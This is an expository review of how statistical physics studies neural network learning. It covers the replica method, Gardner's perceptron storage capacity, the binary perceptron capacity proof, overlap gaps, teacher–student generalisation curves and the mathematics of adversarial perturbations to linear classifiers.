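# Statistical physics of generalisation and adversarial robustness in neural networks: what solvable models show

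## How statistical physics studies learning

The statistical physics of learning applies the physics of large disordered systems, especially magnets, to artificial neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means setting those weights so that the function gives the right output on a list of examples. Theorists in this field mostly study the generalisation error, which is a trained network's probability of giving a wrong answer, or its average loss, on new examples from the same source as the training data. More recently they have also studied how easily somebody can make a network fail by changing an input slightly. Practical networks are too complicated for exact calculation, so theorists work on much simpler models. Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, compares such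 a model to a bridge made of ice-cream sticks, which still gives a rough idea of the physics of a real bridge.

### Training as a search for low energy

The methods come from the study of spin glasses. Each atom in a magnet has a small magnetic moment, called a spin, which in the simplest models points either up (+1) or down (−1). In a spin glass, the couplings between spins have random signs, so some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. Usually no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. Pei (2025), in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, writes the energy as H = −Σ J_ij σ_i σ_j, where σ_i is the spin at site i and J_ij is the random coupling between spins i and j. The spins can flip while the couplings stay fixed, and physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder.

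In a learning problem, the weights take the place of the spins and the training set that of the couplings. The perceptron is the easiest case. It multiplies each of the d coordinates of an input by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, define its energy as the number of training examples it misclassifies. Because the examples are random but stay fixed while the weights vary, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, identify the data with the quenched disorder. Two training sets are then like two samples of the same alloy. Training is a search for weights of low energy. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, extend the analogy to deep networks, with the loss as the energy. They caution that the loss is not strictly a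 physical energy function, since it depends on the data and typically shifts when the training procedure changes.

Much of the theory leaves the search itself aside and measures how much of weight space lies at each energy. At temperature T a physical system occupies a state of energy H with probability proportional to e^(−βH), where β = 1/T. The normalising constant of these probabilities is the partition function,

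Z = ∫ e^(−βH(w)) dw,

with the integral running over all allowed weight vectors w. When β is very large only the lowest energies count, and if some weights get every example right, Z becomes the volume of the set of such weights. The average energy, and with it the training error, follows from log Z by differentiation. Strictly, all this describes a network that somebody picks at random with these probabilities. A practical training algorithm need not pick that way, and Gabrié and colleagues report that effective algorithms seem biased towards solutions that generalise well.

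### Why the logarithm

Z differs from one training set to the next, so a general statement about learning needs an average over training sets. Averaging Z itself gives the wrong answer, because Z is exponentially large or small in the number of weights and a few unusual training sets can outweigh all the others.

Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, illustrate the difference between averaging log Z and averaging the partition function Z with an invented system of N variables, in which Z equals e^(−βN) with probability 1/N and e^(−2βN) otherwise. For N = 1,000 and β = 1, the free energy per variable, −(log Z)/(βN), is 2 in an average of 999 samples out of 1,000. Averaging log Z gives 1.999, close to the value of 2 that a single large sample will almost certainly have. Averaging Z before taking the logarithm gives about 1.007, because the rare samples with the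 larger Z contribute almost all of the average.

In most systems of interest, the free energy per variable is self-averaging: in a large system, nearly every sample has the same value. Physicists therefore average log Z (the quenched average), and the result describes a typical training set. Taking the logarithm after averaging Z (the annealed average) is far easier and, because the logarithm is concave, gives a lower bound on the true free energy. Averaging log Z is hard, and physicists usually do it with the replica method, a non-rigorous calculation with several copies of the system.

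### Teacher and student

A theory of generalisation must assume that the training labels follow some rule. In the teacher–student model, that rule is a fixed network, the teacher, which labels random inputs. A second network, the student, learns from these labelled inputs, and its generalisation error is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a new input. Zdeborová and Krzakala concede that traditional statistics would not assume knowledge of the process that generated the data, but they accept the assumption because it makes exact results possible. The assumption also provides a benchmark, the Bayes-optimal error, which is the lowest average error that any learner could reach with full knowledge of how the data were generated.

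When teacher and student are both perceptrons and the inputs have no preferred direction, the error depends only on the angle θ between their weight vectors. An input may have thousands of coordinates, but only its projection onto the plane containing the two weight vectors affects either output. This projection has no preferred direction either, so a drawing of the plane is enough to work out the error.

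If the teacher's weight vector points from the centre of a clock face to twelve, the teacher outputs +1 for inputs in the upper half and −1 for those in the lower half, so its border runs from nine to three. If the student's vector points to two o'clock, at an angle of 60° to the teacher's, its border is perpendicular to that vector and runs from eleven to five. The two disagree only between nine and eleven, where the teacher outputs +1 and the student −1, and between three and five, where the outputs are reversed. These two wedges cover 120° of 360°, or a third of all inputs. For a general angle θ between the vectors, the wedges cover 2θ out of 2π, so the generalisation error is θ/π. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, give this formula with a similar picture.

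In the same example, suppose teacher and student each have 1,000 weights of +1 or −1 and agree on 750 of them. The cosine of the angle is (750 − 250)/1,000 = 0.5, so θ is 60° and the student is wrong on one new input in three, although three quarters of its weights are right. To reduce the error to 10%, the angle must shrink to 18°, which requires agreement on about 976 weights. If the teacher's labels are noisy, some error remains however good the student is. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the formula for this case. When the noise has the same variance as the teacher's weighted sum, even a perfect copy of the teacher disagrees with a quarter of the labels.

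The cosine of θ is an order parameter, a term from magnetism, where one number, the magnetisation, summarises the state of an enormous number of spins. Larger networks need more order parameters, such as one overlap between each student unit and each teacher unit, but their number stays finite as the input dimension grows if the number of hidden units is fixed. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) calls these order parameters sufficient statistics for the generalisation error.

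### What "solvable" means

Order parameters fluctuate from one training set to another, and the fluctuations vanish only when the system is infinitely large. Theorists therefore work in the proportional limit, where the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow to infinity together while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. A perceptron has d weights, so it needs on the order of d examples to determine them, and α is the number of examples per weight.

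A model is solvable when, in this limit, a few equations give the error exactly as a function of α. Horner and Kühn work out a case that needs no replicas. Their student follows the Hebb rule: its weight vector is the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Split every input into a part along the teacher's vector and a part perpendicular to it. After multiplication by the label, the parallel parts all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to α. The perpendicular parts point in random directions and add up like the steps of a random walk, so their sum grows only as √α. The ratio of the two sums is the tangent of θ, and with the constants put in, the error is

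ε(α) = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2α)).

The student is wrong on 29% of new inputs when it has as many examples as weights, 12% when it has ten times as many, and 4% when it has a hundred times as many.

Most solvable models have no such closed formula. Tanner and colleagues, for example, obtain eight equations in eight unknowns and solve them numerically, but the result is equally exact in the limit. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, point out that the early results relied on heuristic methods and lacked a provably efficient algorithm that reached the predicted error, which made them hard to test. Mathematicians and physicists have since closed both gaps for single-layer networks. An exact answer for an idealised model may still be wrong for a real network. Horner and Kühn held that the approach is incomplete until someone shows that its main findings hold without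 the idealisations.

### Typical case against worst case

Statistical learning theory, the older mathematical tradition, instead uses bounds on generalisation that hold for every distribution of inputs and every rule behind the labels. *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010) remarks that computer scientists sometimes want bounds of a similar kind, which hold for any choice of the couplings. The classical results on generalisation use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of networks can label in every possible way. With high probability, the gap between generalisation error and training error is at most of order √(VC dimension/n) for all settings of the weights at once. For perceptrons the VC dimension is d, so the bound is of order 1/√α.

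A sharper bound uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best network in the class can fit random labels. Abbara and colleagues computed it for perceptrons on Gaussian inputs and compared it with the teacher–student error. Below α = 2, a perceptron can typically fit any random labels, so the complexity equals 1 and the bound only limits the error to at most 100%. Above α = 2, the bound falls as 1/√α, while the error of a student that fits all of its teacher's labels falls as 1/α. Ignoring constants, at α = 100 the bound is 0.1 and the student's error is 0.01.

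The bound is loose because it allows for labels that are unrelated to the inputs, unlike real labels. The comparison also favours the physicists' result, because the student learns a rule produced by a network of its own kind. Abbara and colleagues call this the optimistic case, and real tasks presumably lie between it and the case of random labels. They also show that the lowest energy per weight on random labels equals (α/2)(1 − R), where R is the Rademacher complexity, so physicists had in effect spent decades calculating a quantity that learning theorists were bounding.

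Statistical physics can also describe the worst student on a typical training set. Among all perceptrons with zero training error, *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* distinguishes the one that generalises worst from the most probable one, and the same kind of calculation covers both. A typical-case theory can therefore give a guarantee for every student that fits a typical training set, but not one that holds for every data source.

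### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network answer wrongly. In the example that Thériault reproduces, a network recognises a panda in a photograph but labels it a gibbon after such a change to the image. Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The ℓ2 size is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ widely. For example, changing each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 1.

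The robust error is the probability that some perturbation of size at most ε makes the network's answer wrong. At ε = 0 it equals the generalisation error. For larger ε, Tanner and colleagues split it into the generalisation error plus a boundary error, which is the probability that the network classifies an input correctly but a perturbation of size at most ε can move that input across the decision boundary.

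A perceptron shows how large that second part can be. Suppose it has 10,000 input coordinates of typical size 1, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and weights of ±0.01, so that the weighted sum also has typical size 1. An attacker can change every coordinate by 0.01, a hundredth of its typical size, in the direction that pushes the sum toward the opposite sign. This shifts the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is enough to flip the output for 68% of inputs. The calculation holds even if the student is an exact copy of the teacher. The attack would change the teacher's answer too, but the definition compares the student's answer with the label of the original input. Some work therefore considers only consistent attacks, which change the network's answer but leave the input's true score, here the teacher's weighted sum, unchanged.

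Adversarial training, the main defence, minimises the total loss on the worst perturbation of each example within a stated size, rather than on the original examples as ordinary training does. For a deep network, practitioners search for the worst perturbation approximately. For a linear classifier with perturbations limited to ℓ2 size ε, a formula gives its effect exactly. The attack lowers each example's margin, its weighted sum times its label, by ε times the length of the weight vector. This formula makes the problem solvable for Tanner and colleagues.

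### A short history

*The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) recounts how John Hopfield built a model of memory in 1982 using theories of spin glasses, materials with no practical use, that dated from 1975. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky soon analysed the model with replicas. Hopfield had fixed the couplings between neurons by a rule, but in 1988 Elizabeth Gardner treated the couplings as variables and calculated the volume of those that store a given set of patterns. Work on perceptrons and small two-layer networks followed through the 1990s. In 2015 Zdeborová and Krzakala described a renaissance in the links between physics and inference. Three years later Aubin and colleagues wrote of a "strong revival" in the theory of neural networks, which they attributed to the success of deep learning and the failure of classical bounds to explain it.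 Giorgio Parisi, who solved the standard model of a spin glass, shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the 2024 prize for work on neural networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count solvable models among five lines of research that they expect to lead to such a theory.

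## How many random examples a perceptron can store

In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many random examples a perceptron can store, and she extended the calculation with Bernard Derrida the same year. The inputs are random and a coin toss decides each label, so the perceptron has no rule to learn and only has to reproduce the labels in its training set. Its storage capacity is the largest number of examples per weight for which some setting of the weights can typically do this.

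The perceptron has N weights and the training set has P = αN examples. The coordinates of each input ξ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The output does not depend on the length of the weight vector w, so Gardner fixed that length at √N. An example with label y then has the stability

Δ = y (w·ξ)/√N,

which is positive when the perceptron gets the example right. Gardner demanded more than a right answer: Δ had to be at least κ, a margin chosen in advance, for every example. Each example removes part of the sphere of possible weight vectors. V is the fraction of the sphere that remains, and the capacity α_c(κ) is the value of α at which V typically vanishes.

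Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for κ = 0, a perceptron with N weights can store about 2N random patterns (recounted in Gong and Li, 2026, *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*). He counted the labellings that a perceptron can produce. For P = 2N inputs in general position, it can produce exactly half of the 2^P possible labellings, and for large N this fraction drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P passes 2N. Gardner's later method gives the same capacity and also works with a margin or with restricted weights, where Cover's count does not apply.

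### The replica calculation

As before, the quantity to average is the logarithm, here log V. The replica method starts from the identity

log V = lim (Vⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

For a whole number n, Vⁿ is the probability that n weight vectors picked at random all store the whole training set. The method is to average Vⁿ for whole n, find a formula for the result, and then let n go to 0 in that formula. Nothing guarantees that the formula holds between whole numbers, which is one reason the method is not rigorous.

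The next step is to average over the data with the n weight vectors held fixed. For one random example and large N, the n stabilities are Gaussian with variance 1, and the correlation between the stabilities of copies a and b is the overlap q_ab = w_a·w_b/N. The probability that all n stabilities exceed κ therefore depends on the weights only through the overlaps. Because the examples are independent, the probability for the whole training set is this probability raised to the power αN. Averaging removes the random data but couples the copies, because they all share the same examples.

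The overlaps can now replace the weights as the variables of integration. To leading order, the fraction of n-tuples with a given matrix of overlaps is exp((N/2) log det q), so

⟨Vⁿ⟩ = ∫ dq exp{ N [ ½ log det q + α log Prob(Δ₁ ≥ κ, …, Δₙ ≥ κ) ] },

where the angle brackets mean an average over training sets. The determinant is largest when the copies are at right angles, as most random vectors in high dimension nearly are. The second term is larger when the copies are alike, since similar perceptrons tend to succeed on the same examples.

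Because N multiplies the whole exponent, a single matrix q dominates the integral when N is large. Finding it for n → 0 requires a guess about its form, and Gardner assumed replica symmetry: every pair of different copies has the same overlap q. The stabilities are then Δ_a = √q t + √(1−q) z_a, with one Gaussian number t common to all copies and a separate z_a for each. Write Ψ(x) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds x, and Dt for the standard Gaussian measure. Keeping only the terms proportional to n gives

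(1/N)⟨log V⟩ = extremum over q of { ½ log(1−q) + q/(2(1−q)) + α ∫ Dt log Ψ((κ + √q t)/√(1−q)) }.

The extremum is the saddle point, and it is a minimum over q. For whole n the exponent is maximised instead, but the number of pairs of copies, n(n−1)/2, is negative when n lies between 0 and 1, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The minimising q is the typical overlap of two weight vectors picked at random from those that store the training set. At κ = 0, this overlap is 0 when there are no examples and about 0.56 when α = 0.96.

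As α approaches the capacity, the remaining weight vectors crowd together and q goes to 1. In that limit the argument of Ψ becomes very large for every t above −κ, and log Ψ(x) is close to −x²/2 for large x. For t below −κ, log Ψ goes to 0. The largest terms in the braces combine into

(1/(2(1−q))) × [ 1 − α ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t+κ)² ].

While the square bracket is positive, this expression shoots up as q nears 1, so the minimum lies at some smaller q and V is positive. Once the bracket is negative the minimum runs off to q = 1, where log V is minus infinity. The capacity is the point at which the bracket is zero:

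1/α_c(κ) = ∫ from −κ to ∞ of Dt (t+κ)².

For κ = 0 the integral covers half of a Gaussian with variance 1, so it equals ½ and α_c = 2, in agreement with Cover. For κ = 1 it is about 1.92, which gives α_c ≈ 0.52.

Replica symmetry fails when the solutions form separate clusters. Two copies then have a high overlap if they are in the same cluster and a low one if they are in different clusters, so no single q describes both cases. The usual remedy is one step of replica symmetry breaking, which sorts the copies into groups and uses one overlap within a group and a smaller one between groups. Further steps divide each group into smaller groups.

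On Gardner's sphere, none of this is necessary when κ ≥ 0. Any point on the straight line between two solutions also has all its stabilities at κ or above, and stretching it back to length √N cannot lower them, so the solutions form one connected piece. The argument fails for negative κ because stretching makes a negative stability more negative. Shcherbina and Tirozzi used this convexity in 2003 to prove Gardner's formula for all κ ≥ 0. *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (Huang, 2024) also credits later work by Stojnic.

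### What a margin costs

Since the weight vector has length √N, the stability Δ is the Euclidean distance of an input from the decision boundary, with a minus sign if the input is on the wrong side. Storing an example with margin κ therefore means classifying it correctly under every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than κ. Gardner's formula thus gives the capacity lost by requiring robustness on the training set, although it was not meant as a theory of adversarial robustness.

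A perceptron with 10,000 weights can store about 20,000 random examples if it only has to classify them correctly. It can store 9,600 with margin 0.5, 5,200 with margin 1 and 2,000 with margin 2. The inputs have length √N = 100, so a margin of 1 protects against changes of 1% of the input's length. This is enough to withstand the earlier attack on all 10,000 coordinates, but it reduces the capacity by almost three quarters. Capacity falls fastest when the margin is close to zero, and a margin of 0.1, a thousandth of the input's length, already reduces it by about 15%.

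A perceptron cannot store a large set of random examples with a margin that is a fixed fraction of the input's length. For large κ the capacity is close to 1/κ², so a margin of c√N allows only about 1/c² examples in total, however many weights there are, or 100 examples at c = 0.1. The formula assumes that κ stays fixed as N grows, but a direct argument gives the same count. A small number of random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so the best weight vector is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, which gives a margin of √(N/P).

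All this concerns stored examples with random labels. The robust error on new inputs requires a rule behind the labels and a separate calculation.

### Binary weights

Suppose that each weight must be +1 or −1, as in the Ising model of a magnet, after which this version is often called the Ising perceptron. There are now 2^N candidate weight vectors, and the count Z of those that store the training set replaces the volume V. The replica steps are the same. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron*, give the replica-symmetric result in a form equivalent to

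(1/N)⟨log Z⟩ = extremum over q and q̂ of { −½ q̂(1−q) + ∫ Dt log(2 cosh(√q̂ t)) + α ∫ Dt log Ψ((κ − √q t)/√(1−q)) }.

The last term is the same as for the sphere. The first two terms count the binary vectors with overlap q, and the auxiliary variable q̂ fixes the overlap at q.

Gardner's last step, letting q go to 1, can be repeated here. At κ = 0 the two conditions for an extremum become 1 − q ≈ √(2/(πq̂)) and q̂ ≈ α/(2(1−q)²). Eliminating q̂ gives α = 4/π ≈ 1.27. *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) confirms that the replica-symmetric equations have a solution only below this threshold, which for general κ is 2/π times the capacity on the sphere.

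But 4/π cannot be the capacity, because N binary weights cannot store more than N random bits. At κ = 0, a given weight vector gets each random label right with probability one half, so the average number of solutions is 2^N × 2^(−αN). Above α = 1, this average goes to zero as N grows, and so does the probability that a training set has any solution.

The mistake is in the criterion for capacity. On the sphere, the volume can shrink towards zero without limit, and its logarithm goes to minus infinity just as the solutions merge. But when Z counts separate vectors, it is at least 1 if any solution exists, so log Z cannot be negative. The replica-symmetric formula for (1/N)⟨log Z⟩, which physicists call the entropy, nevertheless turns negative well before q reaches 1. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard proposed that the capacity is the point where the entropy reaches zero, at α ≈ 0.833 for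 κ = 0. At that point q is only about 0.56, and the three terms of the formula, roughly −0.56, 1.47 and −0.91, sum to zero.

One step of replica symmetry breaking explains this. Solutions in the same cluster have an overlap of 1, so a typical cluster has no appreciable size. Gong and Li describe the prediction that each cluster contains fewer than exponentially many solutions and that different clusters differ in a finite fraction of the weights. Physicists call this frozen replica symmetry breaking. Because clusters are this small, counting them gives the same entropy as counting solutions, and the replica-symmetric formula remains correct until the entropy reaches zero. Huang's description of the model as replica symmetric is therefore consistent with Krauth and Mézard's capacity.

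The formulas can be derived without replicas. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) recovers the replica-symmetric and one-step versions by adding weights and examples to a finite system and tracking the change in log Z. Its general formula, which allows any number of steps, agrees with one that OpenAI published in 2026 for constraints that penalise low stability smoothly. Franchini and colleagues handle the perceptron's all-or-nothing constraint by substituting it into the result.

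### From 0.833 to a theorem

The perceptron problem is not convex when the weights are binary, and for a long time mathematicians could prove very little about it. In the late 1990s Kim and Roche, and separately Talagrand, showed that the capacity at κ = 0 lies strictly between 0 and 1. Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, extended Talagrand's early proof of the replica-symmetric formula, but only for small α.

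The standard way to prove that solutions exist is the second moment method, which uses the inequality Prob(Z > 0) ≥ ⟨Z⟩²/⟨Z²⟩. It works if ⟨Z²⟩ is not much larger than ⟨Z⟩². In the binary perceptron, ⟨Z²⟩ is exponentially larger, because the solutions for a given training set lean towards a common centre that varies between training sets, and the rare training sets with an unusual centre dominate both averages. This is also why the simple average above gives 1 instead of 0.833.

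Ding and Sun dealt with this by first estimating the centre with approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose behaviour on large random data is known exactly. They then counted only the solutions in a suitable position relative to the estimate. They showed that, for every α below the Krauth–Mézard value, solutions exist with a probability that does not shrink to zero as N grows. Their proof assumed that an explicit function of one variable has its maximum at zero, which they checked only with non-rigorous numerical integration. Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, proved that the change from solvable to unsolvable is abrupt. Combined with a later extension by other mathematicians, this raises the probability in Ding and Sun's result from positive to close to 1.

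An upper bound is harder to prove, because discarding inconvenient solutions can help to show that some exist but never that none do. Huang instead chose the centre first, then drew a training set consistent with it. Huang showed that if solutions are sufficiently unlikely in this artificial model, they are also unlikely in the original one, and in the artificial model a plain average of Z is enough. This gave the matching upper bound, again under a numerical condition, which is that an explicit function of two variables never exceeds zero. Plots suggested that the condition holds, but could not prove it for the whole infinite plane of values the variables can take. The best unconditional upper bound at the time was 0.847.

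*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) supplied the last step, a computer-assisted proof of both conditions. The computation used ball arithmetic, which gives a guaranteed error bound for each number, and a change of variables that mapped Huang's infinite plane to a bounded region. The capacity at κ = 0 lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both Gaussian and ±1 inputs. This confirmed the prediction Krauth and Mézard had made 37 years earlier.

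### Isolated solutions and the algorithms that miss them

Solutions exist up to 0.833, but this does not guarantee that anyone can find them. Krauth and Mézard's clusters of negligible size suggested that the search would be difficult. In 2013 and 2014, Huang, Wong and Kabashima computed how many solutions lie at each distance from a typical one. They found that a typical solution is isolated, and that reaching the next one requires changing a finite fraction of all the weights.

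Gong and Li proved this in October 2026 for every α at which solutions exist and for every margin. The reason is that every weight enters every constraint, so reversing one weight shifts all P weighted sums by an amount of order 1. A number of examples of order √N have a weighted sum that close to the limit, and the flip breaks each of these with a fixed probability. For N = 10,000 and α = 0.5, a flip breaks several dozen examples by a rough estimate, and the chance that a particular flip breaks none is negligible. In many other constraint problems, each variable appears in only a few constraints, so solutions have close neighbours as long as the constraints are sparse enough.

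Efficient algorithms find solutions at positive α, as experiments have shown since 2006 and proofs have confirmed for small α. If all solutions were isolated, a search should fail at any α, because nothing near a solution would indicate that it is there. In 2015, physicists proposed that although most solutions are isolated, there are also rare, dense regions where solutions have many neighbours, and that the algorithms tend to reach these regions. Abbe, Li and Sly later proved that at small α, a cluster of solutions connected by single flips stretches across almost the whole space. Gong and Li proved that any such cluster holds a vanishing fraction of all solutions. For Gaussian inputs, they also show that any stable algorithm that reliably succeeds must find these rare solutions, where "stable" means that a slight change in the training set changes the output only slightly.

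This limits how far the replica calculation applies to training. The calculation describes a solution picked at random from all solutions, and no known efficient algorithm picks that way. To describe the dense regions, theorists give extra weight to solutions with many others around them. Using this approach, *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a second threshold below capacity. Below this threshold, the densest regions belong to one huge connected structure. Above it, the structure breaks up, and the best known algorithms stop working there in numerical tests. It is still unknown whether the algorithms fail at exactly the point where the structure breaks up.

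A firmer argument for failure uses the overlap gap. In its simplest form, this property means that no two solutions have an overlap in some interval between q and q + ε. Suppose that a stable algorithm solves the problem as its training set gradually changes into a completely new one. Its output changes in small steps, so the output's overlap with the original solution, which starts at 1, also changes in small steps. If the first and last outputs are far enough apart, the overlap ends below the gap, so at some point it must fall inside the gap, which no pair of solutions can do. The full argument needs the gap to hold also for solutions of different training sets, and stronger versions rule out groups of m solutions whose overlaps all lie in the interval. The threshold for the gap can only fall as m grows, so large m gives the best bound on what stable algorithms can do.

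The symmetric binary perceptron requires every weighted sum to lie between −κ√N and κ√N. When κ is small, solutions exist for far more examples than known algorithms are guaranteed to handle. Benedetti and colleagues give the capacity as about 1/log₂(1/κ), while the best algorithm with a guarantee works only up to a multiple of κ². At κ = 0.01, these are 0.15 and, ignoring the constant, 0.0001. The overlap gap for large m starts at a multiple of κ² log₂(1/κ), or about 0.0007 on the same basis. This suggests that most of the difference comes from the problem and little from a poor choice of algorithm. In Benedetti and colleagues' own model, the output alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. When it alternates very quickly, solutions exist up to α = 1, but the overlap gap is present at every positive α.

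Some algorithms succeed despite an overlap gap. Gaussian elimination quickly solves systems of random linear equations over 0 and 1 even when their solutions are widely separated, because it uses the algebra of the equations and is not stable. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the binary perceptron, but the claim that no efficient algorithm works in its hard region remains a conjecture.

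## A perceptron that learns a rule from a teacher

Gardner's calculation becomes a theory of generalisation when the labels come from a teacher perceptron instead of coin tosses. Engel and Van den Broeck, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, call the perceptron the "hydrogen atom" of the field and begin with a small example. Its 20 inputs encode two ten-digit binary numbers, and the rule is to output +1 if the first number is larger. A perceptron follows this rule exactly if its weights double from one digit to the next and have opposite signs for the two numbers. A perceptron trained on a few hundred of the roughly one million possible pairs already makes few errors on the rest.

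In the general model, the teacher's N weights are random and its labels contain no noise. The teacher's own weight vector therefore fits any training set, so there is no capacity to calculate. The remaining question is how far a student typically is from the teacher when it fits all P = αN examples.

### Continuous weights

Suppose we pick the student at random from all weight vectors on the sphere that fit the training set. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats training as a random process with a temperature that sets how many errors it tolerates. At zero temperature, this process leads to the distribution we use here.

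The replica steps are Gardner's, with one change: the teacher is also a random vector that fits every example, so it enters the calculation as one more copy of the student. A random student then has the same typical overlap q with the teacher as with another random student. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, derive this equality, the Nishimori condition, from Bayes' rule. To somebody who sees only the training set, nothing distinguishes the teacher from any other vector that fits it. With V again the fraction of the sphere that remains, and Ψ and Dt as before, the result is

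(1/N)⟨log V⟩ = extremum over q of { ½ log(1−q) + q/2 + 2α ∫ Dt Ψ(ut) log Ψ(ut) }, where u = √(q/(1−q)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/√(1−q) = (α/π) ∫ Dt e^(−qt²/2) / Ψ(√q t).

The student's error is arccos(q)/π. At α = 1 the equation gives q ≈ 0.49 and an error of 34%, and at α = 10 it gives q ≈ 0.98 and an error of 6.2%. The Hebb rule's errors at the same values of α are 29% and 12%. With few examples, a random student that fits all of them therefore does worse than this simple rule, which need not fit them all. For large α the integral tends to about 2.26, and the error becomes 0.625/α. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, by Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, gives the same value.

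A rough argument explains why the error falls as 1/α. A new example rules out some of the remaining students only if they disagree about its label. If these students fill a region of angular width θ, the chance that they disagree is proportional to θ, so useful examples become rarer as the region shrinks. Each useful example removes a fixed fraction of the region's volume, which is proportional to θ^N. As α grows, log θ therefore falls at a rate proportional to θ, so 1/θ grows in proportion to α.

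The Bayes-optimal learner takes a vote among all students that fit the training set. In a large perceptron, the vote gives the same answer as a single student whose weight vector is the average of theirs. This average has overlap q with the teacher and its length is √q times theirs, so the cosine of its angle to the teacher is q/√q = √q. The error is arccos(√q)/π, which is 25% at α = 1, 4.4% at α = 10 and about 0.442/α for large α.

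The random student's error is √2 times larger because it is √2 times further from the teacher than the Bayes-optimal student is. The teacher and the random student are both random points in the region, and the Bayes-optimal student is at its centre. In high dimension, the lines from the centre to two random points are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so the distance between the points is √2 times their distance from the centre. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) finds that the ratio of the errors also approaches √2 when the labels are noisy.

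Practical algorithms minimise a loss instead of drawing a weight vector at random or taking a vote. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proved the replica predictions for convex losses with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Simulations with 1,000 weights agreed closely with the predictions, which are for the limit of infinitely many weights.

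| Student | Error at large α | At α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb rule | 0.399/√α | 4.0% |
| Square loss | 0.2405/√α | 2.4% |
| Random student that fits all examples | 0.625/α | 0.63% |
| Largest margin | 0.500/α | 0.50% |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.442/α | 0.44% |

Logistic regression with the best penalty comes within about 0.00001 of the Bayes-optimal error without taking a vote over a high-dimensional region. Aubin and colleagues know of no general criterion that determines which losses achieve the 1/α rate. They also warn that logistic regression does very poorly when the teacher's labels are not linearly separable.

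Worst-case theory comes closer to these curves than the general bound of order 1/√α suggests. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, cites a VC bound of order 1/α, up to a logarithm, for students that can represent the teacher's rule and fit every example. For continuous weights, the worst-case curve therefore has nearly the right shape and is mainly too high. Bounds based on the margin fail. As examples accumulate, the largest possible margin shrinks so fast that the bound Aubin and colleagues tested grows as √α while the error falls.

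### Binary weights and the sudden jump

When the weights of teacher and student are all +1 or −1, the error does not fall smoothly to zero. Counting the students that survive the training set gives most of the explanation. A student that differs from the teacher in a fraction p of its weights has error ε = arccos(1−2p)/π. There are about e^(N H(p)) such students, where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), and each fits all αN examples with probability (1−ε)^(αN). The average number of survivors is therefore about

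exp{ N [ H(p) + α log(1−ε) ] }.

H(p) is an entropy because it counts students, and −α log(1−ε) acts as an energy that penalises their errors. If the bracket is negative, a large system almost never has a student at that distance that agrees with the teacher on every training example.

Students unrelated to the teacher (p = ½) disappear at α = 1. Those with only 1% of their weights wrong disappear earlier, at α ≈ 0.85, because there are few of them and each still misclassifies 6.4% of inputs (for small p the error is about (2/π)√p). The last to disappear, at α ≈ 1.448, have about 15% of their weights wrong and an error of 25%. Only the teacher is then left. Learning therefore cannot end with a gradual approach to the teacher, because the students close to it are already gone.

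On the sphere the same competition gives a smooth curve. Students exist at every angle θ from the teacher, and their volume is roughly θ^N. When θ is small, the exponent per weight is log θ − αθ/π. This is largest at θ = π/α, which moves steadily towards the teacher as α grows.

The average number of survivors is larger than the typical number, for the same reason that a simple average overestimated the storage capacity. The replica calculation corrects this and gives a jump at α ≈ 1.245. Just below this value, a typical surviving student has 85% of its weights right and an error of about 26%. The teacher is the only solution just above it, so the error drops to zero.

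Györgyi reported this transition in 1990, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. It is first-order, like the freezing of water, so the system jumps from one state to another without passing through those in between. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* describes a similar jump, at low temperature, for a perceptron with discrete weights and a linear output, so the sign function does not cause the jump.

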